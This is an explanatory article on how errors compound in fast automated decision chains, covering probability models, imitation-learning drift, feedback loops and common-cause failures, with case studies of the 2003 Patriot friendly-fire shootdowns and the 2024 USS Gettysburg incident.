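# How errors compound in fast automated decision chains with little human review

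## How an error grows in an automated decision chain

An automated decision chain is a sequence of steps, from sensing through deciding to acting, where each step uses the output of the one before. Such chains screen payments, trade shares, guide missiles and write software, and many of them run faster than a person can follow. A small mistake near the start can grow into a large loss as later steps build on it, repeat it or react to it, a process usually called compounding.

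When a customer pays by card, for example, the shop's terminal reads the card and the amount. The bank's software looks up the customer's record and calculates a fraud score. If the score is above a threshold, the bank refuses the payment and blocks the card. This all takes a second or two. Now suppose that a clerk once typed the wrong country into the customer's address. The terminal reads the card correctly, the scoring formula works as designed, and the rule applies the right threshold, but the bank blocks the card because the software treats groceries bought near the customer's home as a suspicious foreign purchase.

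Only one step in that story went wrong, so it helps to define the per-step error rate narrowly, as the chance that a step goes wrong given correct input. A step that handles bad input as designed adds nothing to the error rate, although it passes the damage on. The bank can unblock the card the next morning, but other chains end in an irreversible action, such as a missile launch, an executed trade or a deletion without backup. In those chains, somebody has to find the error before the last step.

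### Where the person stands

Human review here means a check by a person who has the information, time and authority to stop an action. Automated systems usually handle it in one of three ways. The bank might hold every suspicious payment until an analyst approves the block, let the block take effect unless an analyst vetoes it, or have no analyst at all. Military writers call these arrangements human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article on military AI, cites definitions of the last two: an on-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force under an operator who can override it, while an out-of-the-loop weapon does so without any human input.

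Approval and veto differ most when the person does nothing. A distracted or overloaded reviewer halts a chain that needs approval, but lets everything through if they only have a veto. Designers still choose the veto where events move too fast for approval. An earlier text of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, allowed human-supervised weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that come too quickly or in too great a number. Current US policy also does not require a human in the loop for autonomous weapons, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

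Labels such as "human in the loop" are imprecise. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that guides itself to the target after a pilot decides to launch it. Whether a human is in the loop depends on whether the term refers to the launch decision or the guidance. People also routinely confuse related terms, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). And a person can be responsible for approving decisions without reviewing them much, for instance because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, over other available evidence. For any particular chain, it is more informative to ask which step a person could have stopped, what that person could see, and how long they had than to rely on the label.

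### Accumulation

The simplest way for errors to add up needs no interaction between steps at all. Suppose that a chain has n steps, that all of them must succeed, and that each succeeds with probability p. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then

p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

If each step succeeds independently with probability p = 0.99, a chain of ten steps succeeds about 90% of the time and a chain of a hundred about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). Failure becomes more likely than success at 69 steps, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of how AI agents fail. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and reading the results.

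Catching and repairing nine errors in ten before the next step builds on them lowers the effective error rate from 1% to 0.1% and raises the hundred-step chain's success rate from 37% to about 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Making every step ten times more reliable would have the same effect but often cost more. Even with these repairs, a thousand-step chain succeeds only about 37% of the time. Repairing nine errors in ten is also difficult. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a small language model later repaired only about 19% of its wrong steps. That rate would raise the hundred-step chain's success rate from 37% to about 44%.

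The formula assumes that each step has the same chance of success whatever happened earlier, and that any unrepaired error is fatal. Real chains tend to violate both assumptions. When a chain can recover from errors, pⁿ underestimates its chance of success. Dependence between steps can make the true figure higher or lower than pⁿ. For example, if one run in a hundred is wrong at every step and the other ninety-nine are flawless, the average error rate per step is still 1%, yet 99% of the runs succeed. Errors do cluster somewhat in AI agents. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that on software tasks, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, treats independent compounding as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

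Wang and colleagues offer a slightly richer model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good and some chance r of recovering. Only about 10% of runs avoid failure for a hundred steps when r is zero, but about 60% do when r is 25%. At that rate, five out of six contaminations end in recovery, so most errors do no lasting harm. The parameters are illustrative, not measured, but the structure seems right to methodical engineers. Unlike pⁿ, the model allows a repair to work several steps after the error, provided it comes before the irreversible action.

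### Drift

In practice, a wrong action often leads to a situation that the system's training did not cover, which makes the next error more likely. This differs from accumulation, in which every step is equally hard. The clearest theory of how one error makes the next more likely comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded decisions.

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes a program that learns to steer a car in a video game by studying screen images paired with a human driver's steering angles. The program makes few errors on images like those it has seen. Sooner or later, though, it steers slightly wrong and the car leaves the centre of the road. The human driver rarely went there, so the images are unfamiliar, and the program makes another, often larger, mistake. Soon the car is off the road. A program that sorts photographs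 doesn't have this problem, because a mistake on one photograph does not change the next photograph it sees.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a worst-case bound on the number of errors made by a program trained to imitate an expert. Let T be the number of steps in a run and ε the program's error rate in situations the expert would meet. If errors didn't affect later steps, the program would make about Tε errors per run. In the worst case, however, the program is wrong at every step after its first error, and there can be nearly T of those steps. The chance of at least one error is about Tε, so the bound is T²ε. For a hundred steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the program would make 0.1 errors per run if errors didn't affect later steps, and the worst-case bound is 10.

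*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a case in which errors do grow quadratically, as the bound allows. A program learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but then has to run on its own predictions. After one mistake, its outputs stay wrong until another mistake happens to flip them back. For the same hundred steps and one-in-a-thousand error rate, the paper's formula gives about 4.7 expected errors. For two hundred steps it gives about 17.7, so doubling the length of the chain nearly quadruples the expected errors.

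More recordings of good driving do not fix this, since good drivers seldom show how to get out of trouble. The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects training data where the learner actually goes:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains on the recording.
2. The program performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert labels each situation the program got into with the action that the expert would have taken there.
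4. The new examples join the old ones, the program trains again on all of them, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

Ross and colleagues tried this on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a bad turn sends the kart over the side. Ordinary imitation, which Bagnell puts at three to four failures per lap, did not improve with more data because the expert's laps were all much alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the character trained by ordinary imitation kept getting stuck against obstacles because the expert had always jumped well before reaching them, and so had never shown what to do when standing right next to one.

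DAgger's guarantee contains a factor u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total error if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the error grows roughly in proportion to T instead of T². If a single wrong action can spoil the rest of the run, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee again allows growth in proportion to T². Training a system on its own mistakes therefore helps least where it can take an irreversible action early in the chain.

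Later results have been both more and less optimistic. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that an imitator's error can grow linearly without further help from the expert, provided the imitator trains with a loss based on how much probability it gave to the expert's action instead of a count of mistakes. This result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the learner uses one set of parameters at every step and can represent the expert. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) finds that when actions vary smoothly, as in steering, the error of simple imitators can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the physical system damps disturbances by itself. More elaborate imitators, such as those that commit to several actions at a time,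 can avoid this in stable systems. If the system may be unstable, no method that only watches the expert can avoid it in general.

The square law is therefore a worst case for one family of methods, and how fast errors actually grow depends on the task. The practical idea behind DAgger has held up well. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) applied it to a small language model that repairs software. The model solved 27.3% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 23.4% when trained with the best of the three existing methods tested.

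### Feedback

In a feedback loop, a system's output affects its later input, so one error can lead to more. A customer whose card payment is wrongly refused will probably try again. If the bank's software counts repeated attempts as a sign of fraud, each retry raises the customer's fraud score and makes another refusal more likely, even though every component may be working as designed.

A little algebra shows how much the strength of the loop matters. Call the size of the first error 1, and suppose that each round returns a share g of the error from the round before. The total is

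1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g), for g between 0 and 1.

| Share returned each round (g) | Total, as a multiple of the first error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 1 | grows without limit |

When g is close to 1, a small change in it has a large effect on the total error. Raising g from 0.9 to 0.95, for example, doubles the total. When g is above 1, each round's error is larger than the last. A loop can also correct errors, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating down in a warm room. In that case g is negative, and at −0.5 the total is two thirds of the original error.

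Real losses are finite because loops end when the money or the buyers run out, or when someone cuts the connection. The share g is rarely constant, and people seldom know it in advance, particularly when the loop runs through other firms' systems. The formula is most useful as a warning that a loop can look harmless for a long time before a small change makes it cause large losses.

The shorter each round is, the less time people have to notice an error. At g = 0.9, about 65% of the eventual damage has occurred after ten rounds. That takes ten days if each round lasts a day, but only a hundredth of a second if each lasts a millisecond.

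### Common cause

The obvious defence against these errors is to add checks, but the checks' miss rates multiply only if the checks fail independently. In that case, if each check misses one error in ten, two in a row let through one in a hundred and three let through one in a thousand.

Checks that share data or a model often fail together. If the bank adds a second fraud program that reads the same faulty address file, the second program will repeat the first one's mistake. If two checks each miss 10% of errors, and half of those misses come from a shared cause, together they let through a little over 5% of errors, about five times the 1% expected if they were independent. A third check with the same weakness barely helps, because the shared 5% passes all three. A human reviewer can have this problem too. Someone who sees only what the machine's screen shows is relying on the same data,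 including any errors in it, so their agreement is weak evidence that the machine is right.

Extra safeguards can also cause accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe the near meltdown of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium installed as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

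### Tight coupling and the time budget

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of such cases after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) argues that two properties together make major accidents almost inevitable. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts of the system can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, which means that "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items" (Perrow, quoted in *When Accidents Are Normal*). In a tightly coupled decision chain, a fault in one step reaches the next before anyone can step in. By "normal" Perrow meant that such accidents are inherent in the system's design, not that they are frequent. He was also sceptical of the usual engineering response, arguing that more warnings and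 safeguards add complexity and may create new kinds of accident. He concluded that people should not build a system in which an accident of this kind would be catastrophic.

The main opposition came from researchers of high-reliability organisations. They studied US air traffic control, two aircraft carriers, power-grid management and firefighting teams, and found that hazardous work went on for years with very few accidents. If they are right, good organisation can make up for a dangerous design. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists their recommendations, which include redundant channels, authority for the people closest to the danger, a strong safety culture, and learning from near misses.

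Dulac and colleagues criticize both camps. They object that the high-reliability school's examples are not tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with limited handovers between them, and it keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct a mistake before it endangers anyone. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. Dulac and colleagues suggest that combat removes this slack, and they mention the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner. They also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he considered only redundancy as a safety measure, when designers can also simplify a system or loosen its couplings. This criticism seems more important than the original dispute because it treats coupling as a design choice, though loosening it usually means giving up some speed or efficiency.

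The most useful measure for a decision chain is its time budget, which is the time between the first sign of an event and the last moment at which someone can still stop the action. A reviewer has to notice the sign, understand it, decide and act. If this takes thirty seconds and the budget is ten, the reviewer can't stop the action in time. The number of cases matters as much as the speed of each one. A reviewer with a hundred alerts an hour has 36 seconds for each, assuming no breaks.

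The budget also determines how dangerous a feedback loop is. Suppose each round returns 1.1 times the previous error. At one round per second, a reviewer who needs thirty seconds faces an error about 17 times the original. At one round per hour, the same reviewer can act before the error first returns. Two common ways to gain time are circuit breakers and deliberate delay. A circuit breaker automatically halts or limits activity when a measured quantity passes a set threshold, so it depends on someone having chosen the right quantity. Deliberate delay is waiting time built into the process whether or not anything looks wrong, so it slows every action, including the great majority that were fine.

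## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, and it can run most of its decision chain without a person. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it.

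### From radar return to launch

A battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where soldiers watch the sky on screens. Bertuccelli's *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (2004), a student case study at MIT, describes a crew of an officer, who identifies targets and decides whether to engage them, and an assistant, who helps identify targets and fires the missile.

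The computer joins successive radar echoes into a track, which is its estimate of one object's path. It uses the track's height, speed and course to classify the object as an aircraft or a type of missile, and shows a matching symbol on the screen. The battery can also query the object by friend-or-foe identification (IFF), a radio exchange in which a friendly aircraft answers with a code.

The next step depends on the mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the system cannot fire until an operator approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

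| Step | What the system does | What the crew can do |
|---|---|---|
| Track | Joins radar echoes into one moving object | Look up the object's flight data and history |
| Classify | Labels it as an aircraft or a type of missile | Compare the label with reports from headquarters or radar planes |
| Identify | Sends an IFF query and shows any reply | Judge whether the object is hostile under the rules of engagement |
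| Decide | Waits for approval, or prepares to fire by itself | Approve or veto |
| Launch | Fires an interceptor, which steers to the target | Abort the interceptor in flight |

Bertuccelli allows about 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 for checking the target, and 20 for choosing a launcher and loading data into the interceptor. The total is 50 to 100 seconds. An al-Samoud, one of the missiles Iraq fired in 2003, flies for three to four minutes, and the interceptor needs part of that time to reach it.

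One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the control logic for the automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely. The Army initially advised against using the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews had to engage ballistic missiles that were too fast for step-by-step human control.

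### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions and so threatens the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired, killing both men in the aircraft.

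The RAF's board of inquiry traced the classification to settings in place before the flight. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the inquiry, the computer's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. An ordinary descent was enough to meet these criteria. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

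An encrypted IFF reply from the Tornado would have prevented the launch, but the board concluded that the aircraft's IFF set had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The computer counted the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile, so the fault also supported the misclassification.

The battery also had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board listed this as a contributory factor, but it may have mattered less than it seems, because a power failure that disabled the aircraft's whole IFF transponder would have stopped the Mode 1 reply too.

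Someone with a wider view might still have recognized the aircraft. But the battery's communications equipment was in transit from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. FlightGlobal, citing the US investigation, reported that the crew were watching up to 50 tracks. They had also engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before.

The board found that the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its soldiers, puts it at under ten seconds. Either way, the crew had little chance to consult anyone. They could have waited, and the board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been risky, because a real anti-radiation missile would have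 kept coming.

US investigators found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew, who were the last step in the chain, had followed the rules of engagement for the type of target on their screen, so they made no per-step error in the narrow sense. The board's criticism of the rules, which it judged too weak to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft, therefore seems more useful than criticism of the crew.

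### The F-16

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to US Central Command in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The first failure in the chain was on the ground, but the public accounts used here don't establish why the radar locked on.

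The pilot then had to interpret the lock. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, suggested in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot may have known only that a missile radar was tracking the jet, and assumed the radar was Iraqi. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense and reviewed Patriot's performance in the war, also describes the battery as "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system".

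The soldiers on the ground made a similar mistake. A reporter with them recalled, in an article copied in the AI Incident Database, that everyone thought they were under Iraqi mortar fire. If the battery had been able to shoot back, the two friendly units might have kept treating each other's reactions as proof of hostility, in a feedback loop that would have ended only when one side was destroyed.

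Other pilots had also become wary of Patriot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes a history of the air war that describes aircrews dropping chaff, turning sharply and calling radar planes to get a Patriot to break its lock.

### The F/A-18

Before the invasion, Patriot crews were already seeing missiles that did not exist. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report by a television journalist who travelled with one battalion, describes soldiers watching what appeared to be a ballistic missile until an employee of the manufacturer, Raytheon, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down an F-18. A battery in Jordan had also had trouble with false tracks, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

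After the Tornado shootdown, commanders tried to add a pause by having batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks they wanted a second look before each engagement.

On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were passing near Karbala on their way back to their aircraft carrier. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to its battalion's command centre, which then labelled one jet's path a missile track. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, reported a missile coming towards it. According to the official summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

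The officer directing the battle at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The officer had either not known this or forgotten it. The pause had put a person back in the chain, but it also meant that an order to ready the launchers had the effect of an order to fire.

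Investigators and experts disagree about what the radars had detected. According to the official summary, the operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says there was no missile and that radar interference had created a false track. The interceptor uses its own radar to search for its target in the last part of its flight, and it found the F/A-18. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longstanding critic of Patriot, suggested in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that batteries close together were picking up each other's radar signals and matching the resulting false targets to real aircraft.

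If Hawley and Postol are right, the agreement between the two batteries was very weak evidence that the track was real, because one source of interference could have caused false tracks on both. Adding batteries would have produced more false tracks that appeared to confirm one another. Whether Hawley and Postol are right may never be settled, since Riggs found that none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

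The crew had a simple check, a console tab that showed whether a target was moving at missile or aircraft speed, but Riggs's sources say the interceptors launched before anyone could read it. About 100 miles to the south, another battery saw the symbol for the second F/A-18 change to that of a missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they were further from the apparent danger and waited to examine the flight data. They held their fire, and the pilot survived. This account comes from unnamed sources, but it is the closest thing in the case to a controlled comparison, because the two batteries belonged to the same battalion and faced similar false alarms on the same night, but one had more time.

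### Training and trust

The Defense Science Board grouped the failures under three headings. Encrypted IFF "performed very poorly", which training exercises had already shown. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace full of friendly aircraft.

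Hawley's laboratory examined how the Army had come to operate that way. Of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine were against ballistic missiles and two (18%) were against friendly aircraft. The general who ran the Army's air-defence centre wanted to know why operators had shown what he called "absolute trust in automation".

Hawley argued in 2007 that training explained much of what went wrong. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem and the information did not reach the training courses. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Army investigators criticized the training as "rote drills", and personnel practices put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. The designers assumed that operators would make up for the computer's mistakes, but nobody tested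 whether they could.

Operators also had very little to do most of the time. The same general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley calls the result automation bias, a tendency that psychologists have since measured in more controlled settings. He argues that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, whatever its formal rules.

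Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusions about operator control, and the RAF board independently criticized the training.

Crews did not always trust the system, however. Riggs's sources say that on the day after the F/A-18 was lost, the screen of the battery that had fired at it showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer believed the display and did nothing. They were probably right about those tracks. But the crews lacked a way to tell real alarms from false ones, so they risked shooting down a friendly jet if they believed every alarm and failing to stop a real missile if they ignored them all.

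### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate classifier gives mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose that a radar follows 1,000 tracks, of which one is a missile and 999 are aircraft. The classifier catches 99% of missiles and mislabels only 1% of aircraft. On average it will raise

- 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 true alarms, and
- 999 × 0.01 = 9.99 false alarms.

The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore 0.99 / (0.99 + 9.99), or about 9%. A soldier who hears that the system is "99% accurate" could easily assume the chance is 99% by ignoring the base rate (how common missiles are among all the tracks).

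Missiles were rarer than this in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine missile engagements, or more than 4,000 flights per engagement. If each flight produced one track, the same classifier would raise about 410 false alarms and 9 true ones, so only about 2% of alarms would be real. For at least half of them to be real, the classifier could mislabel at most about one aircraft in 4,600.

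An independent second check such as IFF helps a great deal, but the Tornado was shot down without one. If IFF correctly cleared nine out of ten of the mislabelled aircraft, the 410 false alarms would fall to 41, and the share of alarms that were real would rise from 2% to about 18%.

In the war itself, nine of the 11 US engagements were against real missiles, a share far above 2%. The whole chain of computer, IFF and crew wrongly engaged about one flight in 20,000, but flights are a poor unit for measuring the failure rate because several batteries might track the same aircraft and others might never detect it. The Defense Science Board estimated that some 60 batteries could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. At two million observations, a failure rate of one in a million would be enough for two shootdowns.

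A missile track on a Patriot screen was probably much less likely to be real than a target the crews fired on. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles and let another six go because of where they would land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. If there were 200 false tracks, those 15 real missiles made up only about 7% of the total. This rough figure suggests that crews and procedures filtered out most of the errors, and that the two shootdowns were the ones they missed.

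### The case for automation

Patriot's defenders point out that commanders expected Iraq to fire missiles with chemical warheads at crowded bases, and that a battery that waited for certainty might fire too late. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that many missiles arriving at once could overwhelm human operators, and that a crew can cause a disaster by trusting the machine too little.

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Other sensors confirmed eight of the nine interceptions, and the Board thought the ninth probably succeeded too. None of the nine incoming missiles caused damage or loss of life. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counts all nine interceptions as successful and credits the system with saving many lives.

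The Army's claims deserve some caution. During the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush said Patriot had hit 41 of 42 Iraqi Scuds, but MIT Technology Review notes that a congressional panel later found it had hit no more than four of 47. The 2003 figures are better founded because of the additional sensors. The Iraqi missiles fired in 2003 were also relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds had, although their short range made them harder to stop in time.

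Even when most alarms are false, a crew may be right to fire, because letting a real missile through could kill far more people than hitting a friendly aircraft. Bertuccelli estimates possibly thousands of deaths for the first mistake and fewer than ten for the second. Suppose an alarm has a 9% chance of being real, a mistaken launch kills two people, and an interceptor always works. Firing then saves lives on average if a missile would kill more than about 20 people. If the chance is 2%, the threshold rises to about 100. A warhead landing on a crowded camp could kill more than 100 people.

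This is a strong argument for firing when the only alternative is to do nothing. It is weaker when the crew has time to look at the target's speed or query it again, since a few seconds of checking may remove most of the false alarms with little added risk. It is also weaker in the Tornado's case, because an anti-radiation missile would have struck the battery, not a crowded base, although losing the battery would have left the troops behind it less protected. All nine of the real missiles that US Patriots engaged were ballistic, and the need for speed against those missiles does not by itself justify the same haste or equally broad criteria for every type of target.

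### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force adopted the quickest remedy, barring Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. The batteries launched no more missiles in the war, so they caused no more friendly losses. But Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles for them to stop, so the war did not show whether approval would have come in time. Hawley notes that approval often could not come in time, and that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

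Other changes dealt with particular links in the chain. The Army added satellite radio to battalion command posts, and software to classify aircraft better and match tracks from different radars. In Britain, the RAF's reviewing commander recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning should work in every kind of IFF failure. Such a warning would expose the hidden fault that made the Tornado's missing IFF reply so misleading. The Defense Science Board also recommended safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control over major actions.

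The Army tested some of its main changes in 2006. It combined a new software version with a fire coordination centre, a larger battalion-level team that would make firing decisions instead of two people in a truck. Hawley, whose colleagues observed the trial, found that simulated friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were "still all-too-frequent". The test unit's training had also fallen short, so it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to the new design and how much to the crews.

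By 2017, Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted the system could be wrong. Trainees practised cases like those of 2003 and learned to question the computer's labels. But courses were not much longer, soldiers still moved on before becoming expert, and similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

Later combat has not settled the matter. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences (Abraham, *Iran war*, 2026). Many observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot, but anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet (New Lines Magazine, *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems*, 2026).

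## USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. Nobody died. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025.

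Gettysburg carries Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles so that a crew can handle many targets at once. The ship ran air and missile defence for the carrier's strike group, which had entered the Red Sea on 14 December to fight the Houthis, an Iran-backed rebel movement in Yemen. To recognize friendly aircraft, the crew relied mainly on encrypted IFF and Link 16, a data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions and identities automatically.

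### The night of 21 December

*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) bases its timeline on the Navy's report. The table combines that timeline with details from Air Force Times, which puts the first launch about a minute later. Times are in UTC, a few hours behind local time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:15 p.m. | Gettysburg reports that it has lost Link 16 |
| 6:17 p.m. | Aircraft leave the carrier to strike Houthi targets |
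| 8:03 p.m. | The strike aircraft start back; a radar plane tracks eight more threats, and some of the returning jets switch to air defence |
| Just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 returns |
| 9:51 p.m. | The last strike aircraft has landed, but some fighters, tankers and the radar plane are still flying |
| 11:23 p.m. | Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks |
| 11:24 or 11:25 p.m. | Gettysburg fires at the first Super Hornet |
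| About 40 seconds later | Gettysburg fires at the second |
| Until almost 11:30 p.m. | The battle watch captain gives no order to stop |

The three-hour Link 16 outage ended more than two hours before the launches, so it cannot by itself explain the mistake. But the plan changed during the outage, because the Houthis had responded earlier than the Navy expected, and the network remained unreliable after it came back. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, did know that strike jets had switched to air defence, and had called his superiors to voice concern.

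Gettysburg took no part in planning the strike. Shukla reports that its crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing and did not have the plan for the defending fighters. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), investigators found that members of the watch team did not understand when aircraft would leave or how they would return.

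### How two jets became two missiles

Gettysburg's encrypted IFF had failed an average of eleven times a day in the week before. It failed five times in the last five hours, about twice that rate. The crew reset it each time but did not report the failures, although the strike group commander had ordered every ship to have fully working IFF. The rest of the group therefore had no reason to doubt Gettysburg's identifications.

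The faults were intermittent. Investigators quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* said that old replies sometimes stayed on the screen and encrypted replies sometimes did not appear. An intermittent fault can be more dangerous than a complete breakdown, because people have little reason to stop trusting a system that worked a few minutes ago. A new shift then took over the ship's combat information centre, where the crew directs the fighting, while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault.

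Around the same time, a helicopter was landing on Gettysburg, so the ship's main radar had reduced coverage until shortly before the launches. The radar plane overhead also had radar trouble. Some radio messages about the returning aircraft went unacknowledged, and the watch team came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. When the Super Hornets appeared, their tracks were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the team mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

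A simple calculation shows how these errors supported each other. Suppose that an unidentified track is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and that hostile tracks never answer an IFF query. If IFF picks up 99% of friendly aircraft, the chance that a silent track is friendly is

0.5 × 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5) ≈ 1%.

If the equipment is faulty and misses half of friendly aircraft, the chance that a silent track is friendly is about 33%. A crew that does not know about the fault would therefore be far too confident that the track is hostile. If the crew knows about the fault but wrongly believes that almost all friendly aircraft have landed, so that only one unidentified track in 50 could be friendly, its estimate falls to about 1%. Correcting only one of the two false beliefs would not have helped much.

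The strike group also faced real missiles. It shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Firing would have been sensible if IFF had been working, all friendly aircraft had landed and the team had correctly recognized a missile, but none of these conditions held.

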